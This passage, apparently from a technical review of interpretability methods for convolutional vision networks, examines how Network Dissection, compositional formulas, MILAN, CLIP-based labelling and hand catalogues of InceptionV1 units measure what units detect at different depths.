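In the middle layers, the computed and human labels sometimes describe the same pattern in different terms. Network Dissection labelled one conv4 unit in the scene-trained network "crosswalk", while people labelled it "horizontal lines". It labelled another "chequered", while people chose "windows". The computed label suggests a more complex concept than the human label for the first unit, and a simpler one for the second. By conv5, the sample labels mostly agree, with "bed", "car" and "mountain" in the scene-trained network and "wheel" and "leg" in the object-trained one.

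The number of unique detectors is also hard to compare between layers of different widths, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Bau and colleagues tested this by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units. The wider network classified scenes about as well as the original, but conv5 had many more unique detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added no significant number of new concepts. In the journal version, they also tripled the width of conv2, conv3 and conv4, and found more unique detectors in all the convolutional layers. AlexNet's convolutional layers range from 96 to 384 units, so some of the differences between them may come from width alone.

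The later work on VGG-16 offers a cleaner comparison, because conv5_1 and conv5_3 both have 512 units. In 2020, Bau and colleagues matched units in conv5_1 to 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. In conv5_3 they found the 51 object classes already mentioned, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The total rose from 70 to 93, and layer width cannot explain the rise. Objects account for the whole net increase, since the small changes in parts and materials cancel out. The 2020 numbers are not comparable with those for AlexNet, because the method had changed to use masks covering 1% of positions, a list of 1,825 concepts, and a segmentation network instead of people to outline them.

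As in 2014, the training task also affected what conv5 units detected. The 2017 study examined AlexNets, or close variants, trained without human labels on tasks such as colouring greyscale photographs or putting the pieces of an image back in order. Their conv5 units included many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The network trained to add colour had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input was greyscale.

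### Deeper networks and deeper layers

Bau and colleagues also ranked architectures by number of unique detectors, with ResNet-152 first, followed by VGG-16, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper architectures seem to allow greater interpretability. They compared only the last convolutional layer of each network, so "deeper" here refers to the number of layers in the whole network, not a layer's position within it.

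This ranking does not show that units become more interpretable from layer to layer. The last layer of ResNet-152 could match more concepts than the last layer of AlexNet even if ResNet-152's middle layers matched more than its last layer.

The journal version acknowledges that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 256 in AlexNet. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG-16 had the most per unit. The networks also differ in ways other than depth and width, and these can affect the count. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, to AlexNet considerably reduced its number of unique detectors, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% compared with 50.0%).

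The journal version does compare layers within networks, covering all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and a selection of layers from VGG-16, InceptionV1 and ResNet-152, all trained on 365 kinds of scene. In all four networks, detectors for objects and scenes were more common in the higher layers. This extends the AlexNet result about what units detect to much deeper networks, but provides little evidence about how purely they detect it.

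### Rotating conv5

One could object that labelling individual units is arbitrary. Each of conv5's 256 units is one axis of the space of their joint activations, but one can also measure activations along any other direction, which is a weighted combination of units. If nearly every direction matched some concept, the units would not be special.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) concluded that high-level units are no more meaningful than random combinations of them. The researchers collected the images that most strongly activated single units and those that most strongly activated random combinations of units, both in networks trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The images for a random combination seemed to share a theme, as did the images for a single unit. The researchers judged this by eye and did not calculate a score.

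Bau and colleagues tested the claim in 2017 by rotating the axes of conv5 in the scene-trained AlexNet. They drew a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which turns the whole space without stretching it, and multiplied the activations at every position by $Q$. For example, suppose one unit has an activation of 10 for lamps, another has 10 for beds, and each is at zero for the other object. After a rotation by 45 degrees, one of the new axes has a value of about 7 for both objects, so it is polysemantic even though each original unit responded to only one of them. With 256 units, each new axis mixes all of them, with positive and negative weights that are typically about one-sixteenth in size.

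No information is lost in this way. If $f(x)$ is the activation of conv5 and $g$ stands for the rest of the network, a modified network can undo the rotation before continuing:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^T r), \qquad r = Q f(x)$$

This network gives the same output as the original for every image. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to use the rotated activations. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy, froze its layers up to pool5, and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

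The number of unique detectors, however, was 80% lower after the rotation. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle. The journal version repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two further AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and one on ImageNet, and found a drop in both. If nameable concepts lay in most directions, the rotation would have replaced one set of concepts with another of about the same size. Training therefore aligned many of conv5's units with concepts that people have words for, although the network could have classified images equally well without this alignment.

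The conflict with the 2013 result is smaller than it looks, because the two studies used different standards. Zhou and colleagues show a random combination of units whose strongest patches all seem to be heads, just like those of the best single unit for heads, but the combination had a lower IoU over the whole dataset. Like the monarch neuron, a random direction can have convincing top images and still match the concept poorly elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues may well have been right about the images they looked at, but those images are not enough to show that a random direction is as selective as a unit.

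The rotation test is also limited because it measures agreement with a fixed list of named concepts, so a rotated axis that responds cleanly to something not on the list counts as uninterpretable. It also compares the units only with random directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that researchers can often find combinations of units that encode single features by using dimensionality reduction, which finds a few directions that capture most of the variation in the activations. Units can therefore be much more interpretable than random directions but still less interpretable than well-chosen ones.

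The rotation test covered only one layer, which is its main limit for the question of depth. Bau and colleagues rotated conv5 in the conference paper, and neither that paper nor the journal version reports a rotation of conv1 through conv4. The results on their project page include rotated versions of a single network, the AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, at five angles. The 2018 removal experiments, which used random rotations as a baseline, also dealt with conv5. The claim by Szegedy and colleagues was also about high-level units, so the dispute never extended to early layers.

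There is therefore no figure from another layer to compare with the 80% drop. If rotating conv1 also removed 80% of the unique detectors, units at both ends of the network would be about equally well aligned with concepts. A loss of 20% would suggest that alignment grows with depth, and a loss much larger than 80% would suggest that it declines. Colour detectors might survive rotation better than object detectors, since a mixture of colour-sensitive filters will usually still prefer some colours to others, but this is a guess without the experiment.

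Even if someone ran the test on conv1, the result would be hard to interpret. A layer can lose only the matches it starts with, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is why the ImageNet-trained AlexNet lost less than the scene-trained one. A unit that responds perfectly to edges at one angle has no match in the list of concepts, so rotation could turn it into an unrecognisable mixture without changing the count. A fair test of early layers would need a score that drops when an edge detector is lost.

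### Why one label cannot reveal a polysemantic unit

A unit may exceed an IoU of 0.04 for several concepts, but the method keeps only the one with the highest IoU. In InceptionV1 trained on 365 kinds of scene, unit 225 in mixed4e is one of the network's two best dog detectors, with an IoU of 0.152, but the images that activate it most strongly include horses as well as dogs. Unit 759 in the same layer is one of the two best airplane detectors, with an IoU of 0.144, and it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Bau and colleagues call these units generalisations, and they may be right, since "four-legged animal" covers both dogs and horses, and "smooth white body" covers both jets and white ellipsoids. But the method would give the units the same labels, "dog" and "airplane", if they combined unrelated things.

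The IoU score does not distinguish polysemantic units from imprecise detectors either. Suppose a polysemantic unit has a mask of 5,000 pixels, half on cats and half on cars, and that cats and cars each cover 20,000 pixels. Its IoU with each concept is 2,500 / 22,500, or about 0.11, so it would receive one of the two names and count as a better detector than the lamp unit above. An imprecise cat detector with 2,500 pixels of its mask on cats and another 2,500 scattered over backgrounds would get the same score for "cat".

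Listing every concept above the cut-off would not be enough to identify polysemantic units, because concepts overlap. A pixel on the leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black", so a unit that responds only to cats' legs could match both "cat" and "leg" and wrongly appear to have two meanings. To recognise a polysemantic unit, one has to know whether its concepts occur in the same places or in different images, and whether they are related.

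A unit can also score low without being mixed. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools. Suppose its whole mask of 5,000 pixels lies on chairs, which cover 200,000 pixels. Its IoU with "chair" is then 0.025, so it does not count as a detector, even though it is purer than most units that do.

Evidence of mixed responses in AlexNet-like networks already existed at the time. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that neurons in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 tend to respond to a variety of concepts. For one fc6 neuron, the synthesised image blended a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever the optimisation started. Network Dissection cannot score such neurons, because a fully connected layer has no activation map to compare with outlines. It can score units in the convolutional layers, but there the cat-and-car unit would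 appear as just another detector. Bau and colleagues could have found the same number of unique detectors in each layer even if half of the detectors in conv5 were polysemantic and none of those in conv1 were.

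## How the list of concepts biases comparisons between layers

Network Dissection can only give a unit a name from its list of concepts, and the list is much longer for some kinds of concept than for others. Bau and colleagues took the names from Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which they assembled from five existing collections of labelled images. A program then assigned a colour name to every pixel. The concepts fall into six categories:

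| Category | Classes | Average number of images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

These classes add up to 1,376, but Network Dissection scores each unit against 1,197 concepts. The paper does not explain the difference. Bau and colleagues merged labels so that each class corresponds to one English word, so the totals probably differ because some words count in two categories. For example, a door can be an object in a room or a part of a car.

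Scenes, objects and parts make up 93% of Broden's classes, while colours and textures make up 4%. Broden has no labels for edges, orientations or curves. The closest labels are textures such as "banded", but these apply to whole photographs and do not record the direction of the bands. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that units for concepts missing from Broden will score poorly.

### Where people found better names

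Bau and colleagues compared their automatic labels with descriptions written by people, using units in the AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. Raters saw 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. They first judged the descriptions that people had written for the 2014 study, and the researchers kept only the units whose description the raters accepted. For those units, raters also judged the automatic label, and a second group judged the human description again.

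| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human descriptions accepted again | Automatic labels accepted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 45 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 20 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 29 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 23 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 20 |

Automatic labels fall furthest short of human descriptions in conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden, whose colours and textures provide good descriptions for only a minority of conv1 units. From conv1 to conv5, the acceptance rate rises by 34 points for automatic labels but by only 9 points for human descriptions. If the human rate reflects how easy the units are to describe, about 25 of the 34 points come from the automatic method and its list of concepts.

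Most of this distortion is in conv1. Between conv2 and conv5, both rates rise by 15 points and the gap between them has no steady trend, so a comparison that starts at conv2 is safer than one that starts at conv1. The test still favours people in every layer, because the researchers selected units whose human descriptions had already passed once.

Human descriptions also did best in conv5, where 76% of units had an accepted description, compared with 59% in conv1 and 49% in conv2. The second group of raters also agreed most often in conv5, and the 9-point difference from conv4 is unlikely to be due to chance with about 200 units in each layer. Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than on shapes and textures. Alternatively, conv5 units may respond more consistently.

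The results for conv1 support the first explanation. A conv1 unit computes a single weighted sum over a patch 11 pixels wide, so the patches that activate it most strongly all resemble the same small pattern. It can hardly respond to two unrelated objects, yet 41% of these units had no accepted description. Most of those failures must come from a lack of suitable words, or from filters whose pattern is too faint or irregular to describe. This argument doesn't apply to conv4 and conv5, where units can respond to unrelated things, so part of the difference between those two layers could reflect a difference in purity.

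### A ceiling on the score

A second bias, against large concepts such as common colours, would remain even if the list had the right word for every unit. The 12.5% limit mentioned earlier is one case of a general ceiling. Suppose that a unit's mask covers a share $m$ of the pixels and a concept covers a share $q$. Their overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the area they cover together cannot be smaller than the larger one. Hence

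$$IoU \le \frac{\min(m,q)}{\max(m,q)}$$

Network Dissection sets $m$ to about 0.005, so a concept larger than the mask has a ceiling of $0.005/q$. Bau and colleagues do not state this limit, but it follows from their definitions by simple arithmetic. To reach an IoU of 0.04, the share $p$ of the mask that lies on the concept must be at least

$$p = \frac{0.04}{1.04}\left(1+\frac{q}{0.005}\right)$$

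The table applies both formulas to concepts of different sizes:

| Share of pixels covered by the concept | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | Cannot reach 0.04 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% (the lamps in the earlier example) | 0.25 | 19% |
| 9.1% (an average colour) | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | Cannot reach 0.04 |

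The eleven colours share all the pixels, so up to seven of them could each cover more than 12.5%. Some probably do, because photographs usually contain a lot of grey, brown and black. The ceiling also helps to explain why Zhou and colleagues found more colour labels when they let the mask cover 4% of positions. If brown covers 20% of the pixels, for example, the larger mask raises its ceiling from 0.025 to 0.2.

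The limit is approximate because the mask does not cover exactly 0.5% of the pixels used for the score. Enlarging the activation map can spread a strong response over more pixels or shrink a weak one. The score also leaves out images without labels from the concept's category. This makes no difference for colours, but it can matter a lot for textures, since a unit may be active over much more than 0.5% of the texture photographs. However, the limit affects textures less, because 47 classes share those photographs and each covers roughly 2% of them.

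The ceiling makes the number of detectors appear to rise more steeply with depth, because most colour detectors are in early layers. It can also cause Network Dissection to label a colour detector as an object detector. Suppose that blue covers 10% of the pixels and sky covers 4%, and that a unit's whole mask is on blue pixels, 70% of them in the sky. The unit's IoU is 0.05 with "blue" and 0.084 with "sky", so Network Dissection labels it "sky", although "blue" describes its response better. This may have happened to the conv1 unit that people had called "blue".

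The problem is different for edge detectors, because Broden labels regions, whereas edges lie along the boundaries of regions. Suppose that a unit responds perfectly to vertical edges, that buildings cover 10% of the pixels, and that 30% of the unit's mask lies on buildings. Its IoU with "building" is only about 0.014. Adding "vertical edge" to the list would raise the score, but it could hardly exceed 0.25. The values in a conv1 map are 4 pixels apart, so the mask around an edge is usually several pixels wide, while the labelled outline would be one pixel wide.

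The shortage of colour names also limits the number of unique detectors in early layers. Suppose that Network Dissection labelled every described unit with the right type of concept and reused a name only when no unused names of that type were left. Given the counts of human descriptions by type, conv1 could then have at most 32 unique detectors for its 57 described units, or 56%. The limit would be 68% in conv2, 80% in conv3, 87% in conv4 and 99% in conv5. Even perfect labelling would produce a rise in the share of unique detectors with depth, because Broden has few names for the things early units detect.

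### Units and concepts without a match

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the matches are few and weak even in the last layer. In the ResNet that Bau and colleagues ranked first, he finds that only a small fraction of units exceed an IoU of 0.04 with any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane". The best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of about 0.30, and Bau and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.04 as the threshold.

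Some of these numbers are less damaging because of the ceiling on IoU. No unit can reach 0.30 with a concept that covers more than 1.7% of the pixels, so 0.30 is a high score for many concepts. Very rare concepts cannot reach the threshold for a match. Broden includes any concept with at least 10 images, and one that appears in 10 of 20,000 images and fills a tenth of each covers only 0.005% of the pixels, which limits its IoU to 0.01. Some of the unmatched three-quarters may therefore be concepts that no unit could match.

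Freiesleben is right that the IoU threshold for counting a unit as a detector needs a justification, especially for comparisons between layers. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The differences between layers may not be equally stable. At a threshold of 0.02, for example, units could count as detectors for colours that cover up to 25% of the pixels, which would add many more detectors in conv1 than in conv5.

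Almost the entire list is unsuitable for medical images. Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, trained AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 to detect cancer in breast X-rays. They used Network Dissection to find the most active regions for each unit, but asked two radiologists and a medical physicist to name what the regions showed. The experts' descriptions, such as "calcified vessels" and "masses with spiculated edge", have no counterpart in a list drawn from everyday scenes and objects.

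Many of the 134 units that Wu and colleagues examined seemed to show a single medical phenomenon. Others had no clear connection with breast cancer, and some mixed phenomena such as masses and calcifications. If the units had been labeled using only Broden's concepts, those that seemed to show a single phenomenon could have looked uninterpretable. Wu and colleagues selected some units because the patches that activated them most strongly mostly contained cancer, so the sample cannot be used to estimate the share of single-phenomenon units in a layer. They also examined only the last convolutional layer of each network, plus the one before it in ResNet-152, because they expected earlier layers to contain mostly low-level gradient features. This is the usual view of how features change with depth, and they did not test it.

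### Combining concepts

One remedy is to keep the list but allow combinations of its concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and search for the formula that best overlaps a unit's mask. There are too many possible formulas to check them all, so they use beam search, which starts with single concepts, extends the best formulas by one concept at a time, and keeps the ten best at each step.

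"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas of concepts to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on 365 kinds of scene. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is expected because longer formulas have more ways to fit the same mask, but single labels can also be misleading. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula that also included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts reached 0.17, and the unit turned out to detect sports fields in general.

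Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. The meaningful group included 28 units whose concepts seem unrelated as words but share a visual pattern. One unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and its images showed that it responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. If they had relied on the words alone, they might have counted these 28 units as polysemantic too, raising that share from 31% to 53%. An incomplete list can therefore affect estimates of purity in late layers as well as the number of detectors in early ones.

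Mu and Andreas examined only this layer and left other layers as an open question, so their results cannot show whether formulas change the trend with depth. Counting unique detectors would not show this either. With single concepts, the 512 units had about 196 different labels, but with formulas of up to ten concepts every unit had its own label, so the count equaled the number of units in the layer.

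Finding formulas still requires images with outlined concepts, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, and the search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions on its form. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. Broden's colours overlap with everything else, so the search may be least reliable where colours matter.

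*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) proposes weighted sums of concepts instead of formulas. A weighted sum can describe how strongly a unit responds, whereas a formula requires an on/off mask. Without a mask, the ceiling on IoU would not apply, but explaining early units would still require suitable concepts.

### Free descriptions

MILAN, a method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), replaces the fixed list with short phrases. Its developers collected descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit from its 15 strongest images. They used these to train a model that writes descriptions for new units. For a set of images $E$, the model looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

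$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

The first term is high if people are likely to describe these images with $d$. The second term lowers the score of phrases that people use for many units, which discourages vague descriptions. The developers set $\lambda$ to 0.2.

The human descriptions are useful in themselves because they cover several layers without relying on Broden. For an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, the wording changed as follows:

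| Layer | Units | Adjectives, share of words | Nouns, share of words | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 26.8% | 38.4% | 153 |
| conv2 | 256 | 26.0% | 37.8% | 297 |
| conv3 | 384 | 24.8% | 40.2% | 412 |
| conv4 | 384 | 19.9% | 43.7% | 483 |
| conv5 | 256 | 17.6% | 45.8% | 486 |

The shift from adjectives to nouns agrees with the earlier finding that units change from detecting colours and textures to detecting objects. The share of adjectives also fell in a scene-trained ResNet-152, from 11.1% in the first layer to 5.5% in the last stage, but it did not fall steadily in the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. In networks that generate images, adjectives were most common in the last layers, which are closest to the image. Adjectives therefore seem to be more common in layers closer to the image, whether the image is the network's input or its output.

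The descriptions also became more varied with depth. Conv2 and conv5 both have 256 units, but people used 64% more different words to describe conv5's units, even though those descriptions were slightly shorter. Broden's list therefore doesn't fully explain the greater variety of detectors in deep layers. The English language may explain part of it, because it has thousands of nouns for objects but few words for the exact angle of an edge.

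In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, units that MILAN described with adjectives were most common in early layers, and those it described with prepositions, such as "on top of", were most common in middle layers. Units whose descriptions contained two words with very different meanings, such as "animals" and "vehicles", were more common in late layers.

This is some evidence that late units are less pure, but the measure is imprecise. A description such as "legs of animals and tables" contains very different words even if the unit responds only to a shape that both kinds of leg share. MILAN can also miss part of a mixture. Its description of a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. The first error would make late layers look more mixed than they are, and the second would make them look purer. The study does not show which is more common.

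The developers also removed units from the network in groups. Removing units described with many adjectives lowered accuracy faster than removing random units, while removing units whose descriptions contained very different words lowered it more slowly. They conclude that units for dissimilar concepts matter less to the network. But the first group is mostly in early layers and the second mostly in late ones, so the result may reflect depth instead, since damage to an early layer affects every layer after it.

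MILAN's descriptions agreed with human ones better than Network Dissection's labels did in all four networks tested. On a score of similarity in wording, MILAN reached 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and logical formulas at most 0.03. The comparison is not entirely fair to the other methods, because Network Dissection's vocabulary lacked textures, which would hurt it most in early layers, and a formula can fit a unit's mask well without resembling anything a person would write.

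### Longer and open lists

CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, can score how well almost any word or phrase fits an image. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses it to name units without anyone having to outline the concepts. The paper compares labels for randomly chosen units in several layers and reports that the method can find low-level concepts in early layers and more specific ones, such as "graduating" and "nursery", in later layers. It also describes Network Dissection as good at low-level concepts, which is hard to reconcile with the 37% acceptance rate in conv1. These examples show that better names are available for units in both early and late layers, but they cover too few units to show whether the trend between layers changes.

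More recent work uses similar models to outline concepts as well as name them. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user enter any list of concepts. A segmentation model marks where each concept appears, and the search for logical formulas then proceeds as before. On the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the formulas fitted the units' activations about as well as those based on human outlines. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones.

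The two approaches had similar scores, but their explanations for the strongest activations shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. In other cases, the images shared a visual pattern for which neither approach had a concept. La Rosa and Gilpin show that users can add missing concepts, such as "shop window", but report that segmentation models still handle patterns poorly. Early layers depend most on patterns, so an open list does not yet remove the bias against those layers. The experiments also cover only the last convolutional layer, so they do not test how selectivity changes with depth.

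### The choice of images

Even with a good list, the result depends on the images used to test the units. Changing the images changes both the activation threshold and the share of pixels that each concept covers. If lamps covered 2% of the pixels in a new collection instead of 0.5%, the highest possible IoU for a lamp detector would fall from 1.00 to 0.25, even though the network was the same.

La Rosa and Gilpin give an example using a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. They first tested its units on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes that also supplied many of Broden's concepts. The explanations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, neither of which is relevant to telling birds apart. The units were responding to something in these images, but the labels are of little use for understanding what the units do with birds.

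The researchers then used bird photographs and a list that included species, colours and body parts. They asked 100 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. Ratings for how well the concepts matched the active regions were similar for the scene images (3.17) and the bird images (3.32), but ratings for relevance to the task rose from 1.51 to 4.30. A label can therefore fit the highlighted regions quite well and still explain the unit's role poorly.

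Unsuitable images may affect late layers more than early ones, since nearly all photographs contain edges and colours but few contain a particular species of bird. If so, they would make late units look less selective, and selectivity would appear to rise less with depth. Broden's shortage of names for early features has the opposite effect, making the rise look steeper.

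## Edge and curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1

Chris Olah and others at OpenAI studied every unit in the first five layers of InceptionV1, conv2d0 to mixed3b, and made up categories to fit the units rather than matching them to a fixed list. They published a catalogue of all 1,056 units in 2020. For each unit, they looked at synthesised images, photographs that activated it, and its weights to the layers before and after. They then grouped units that detect similar things. Some groups have about a dozen units that detect the same pattern at different angles or in different colours.

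Many of these patterns have no name in Broden. The catalogue also notes units in mixed3b whose Network Dissection labels seem too advanced for such an early layer. For instance, unit 372 best matches "cat" but appears to respond to whiskers pointing left.

### Feature visualization

The synthesised images come from feature visualization, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) applied to InceptionV1 over many layers. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. A program then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. The result approximates

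$$x^* = \arg\max_x a_k(x)$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ for image $x$. In practice the search needs some restrictions. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built images from waves instead of separate pixels and shifted or distorted them slightly at each step. When they used separate pixels, the images resembled noise.

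Photographs alone can mislead about what a unit detects, because things that often occur together are hard to separate. Many of the photographs that most activate one curve unit show clocks, but the image synthesised for this unit contains a curve and no clock. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) argues that such an image shows what causes the unit to activate, since every change from the initial noise raised the activation. This argument is more convincing for the main pattern than for the details, because the restrictions on the synthesis also shape the image. The same article discounts some patterns in its own images because they probably lie outside the region that affects the unit.

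A single synthesised image shows only one extreme of a unit's behaviour. To look for others, researchers can synthesise several images at once and add a diversity term that favours differences between them. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) used varied images to study VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. Images that look quite different can activate a unit for the same reason. For example, one unit in conv3_1 responded to a dark grid at any angle and position, while another responded to a circular shape of various sizes and colours in the lower half of its receptive field.

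### From edges to boundaries

The table lists some of the main groups in each layer. The receptive field sizes come from the formula given earlier, using the widest filters in each module.

| Layer | Units | Widest receptive field, in pixels | Some of the main groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 | Gabor filters (44%), colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | Gabor and complex Gabor filters, low frequency, colour contrast |
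| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures, colours |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 | High-low frequency (6%), curves, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 480 | 91 | Boundaries, curves (2%), spirals, fur, early heads |

A Gabor filter responds to an edge or a few stripes at one angle, and a colour contrast unit responds to a change between two nearly opposite colours, such as blue and yellow. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) notes that first-layer units often prefer particular orientations and stripe widths, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article on the catalogue, Gabor filters and colour contrast units make up 85% of conv2d0.

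The catalogue calls even the sorted filters in conv2d0 "messy" compared with first-layer filters in other networks, and suggests that training may have adjusted the early layers poorly. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, which made deep networks easier to train.

Filters in conv2d1 are one position wide, so each unit combines the values of conv2d0 units at the same place. A complex Gabor unit responds to an edge regardless of which side is dark because it adds units that respond to light on the left to units that respond to light on the right. The same kind of sum could produce a polysemantic unit, but here "vertical edge" describes both cases.

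Conv2d2 combines edges at neighbouring positions into lines, corners and tiny curves. Its units still respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern. Mixed3a adds units that detect small circles and triangles, and others that respond to the absence of colour. The latter have large negative weights from colour units, so any strong colour suppresses them.

Units in mixed3b include detectors for boundaries between objects, which combine edges with changes in colour and texture, and simple detectors for very small heads. According to the catalogue, many other units in the layer are hard to describe because they do not match a simple low-level feature and are not yet specific to any object. Some seem to be partial detectors for an animal's body part that also respond to many other things.

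Units that are hard to interpret also occur much earlier. Olah's team could not categorise unit 44 in conv2d1, and Gorton (2024) judges it quite polysemantic in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The unit responds to changes in brightness at several angles, to colour contrast and to complex Gabor patterns. The catalogue lists "double curve" units in mixed3b, such as unit 359, which respond to curves at two very different angles and are probably polysemantic.

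Dey and colleagues tested whether a program could recover some of the catalogue's categories in the first two layers. They used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which activations vary independently, and synthesised images for each of 16 directions. The images showed all seven properties the researchers had expected from the catalogue, three for Gabor filters (angle, stripe width and the position of light and dark) and four for pairs of contrasting colours. This result supports the catalogue's main groups, but the researchers interpreted the images themselves and warned of confirmation bias. They had no expectations for the uncategorised units, so the test cannot show whether those units respond to anything coherent.

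### High-low frequency detectors

Researchers expected to find edges and curves, so finding unexpected patterns is a better test of sorting units by hand. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes 15 units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. Photographs that activate them often show a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. But the units also respond to watermark text, so they do not simply detect the edges of objects.

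The researchers drew artificial patterns with a fine texture on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle and the difference in scale. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the 15 units covered the full circle. Each unit responds this way because its weights from fine-texture units in conv2d2 are positive on one side and negative on the other, while its weights from coarse-texture units are the reverse. The researchers confirmed these two sets with non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the weights down into a few shared patterns.

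Mixed3b uses these units mainly to detect boundaries. Of the 20 mixed3b units with the strongest total connections to them, eight detect boundaries of some kind. Similar units also appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

Others have found similar responses independently. Entezari and Bair (2019) showed AlexNet simple shapes and found a set of units that responded to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports neurons that respond to a fine texture in one part of the receptive field and a fixed coarse pattern in the other. The group is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of how Olah's team sorted the units.

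### The evidence on curve detectors

The most detailed study of any early units is *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020). It examines ten units in mixed3b, each of which responds to curves at a preferred angle. The researchers claim that curves cause the responses, that the units respond to many kinds of curve, that they are pure (they have no meaningful second function), and that together they cover all angles.

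Feature visualization produced curves every time, even with a diversity term. The units are therefore unlikely to respond as strongly to any other pattern, but this method could miss weaker responses. To check for these, the researchers also examined how one of the units, 379, responded to ordinary photographs.

Unit 379 activates positively in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted over 800 images into four categories without seeing the activations: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each activation range, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. The images that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves at the preferred angle. Weaker activations came mostly from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or slightly rotated, but also from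 many images labelled as unrelated.

Such weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so most images labelled as curves also produce a weak response or none. The researchers did not calculate how precision and hit rate vary with the cut-off, because labelling errors among the many weak responses would dominate the hit rate. Unit 379 would therefore probably struggle to meet the moderate standard that Gale and colleagues set for detectors, even though it is among the best-studied units in any vision network.

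The researchers instead weighted each image by its activation to estimate how much of the unit's total output comes from curves. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 at 100 positions and 300 at another five. The five strong responses contribute 1,500 of the total 2,500, or 60%, although they make up less than 5% of the positions. For unit 379, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of its total output.

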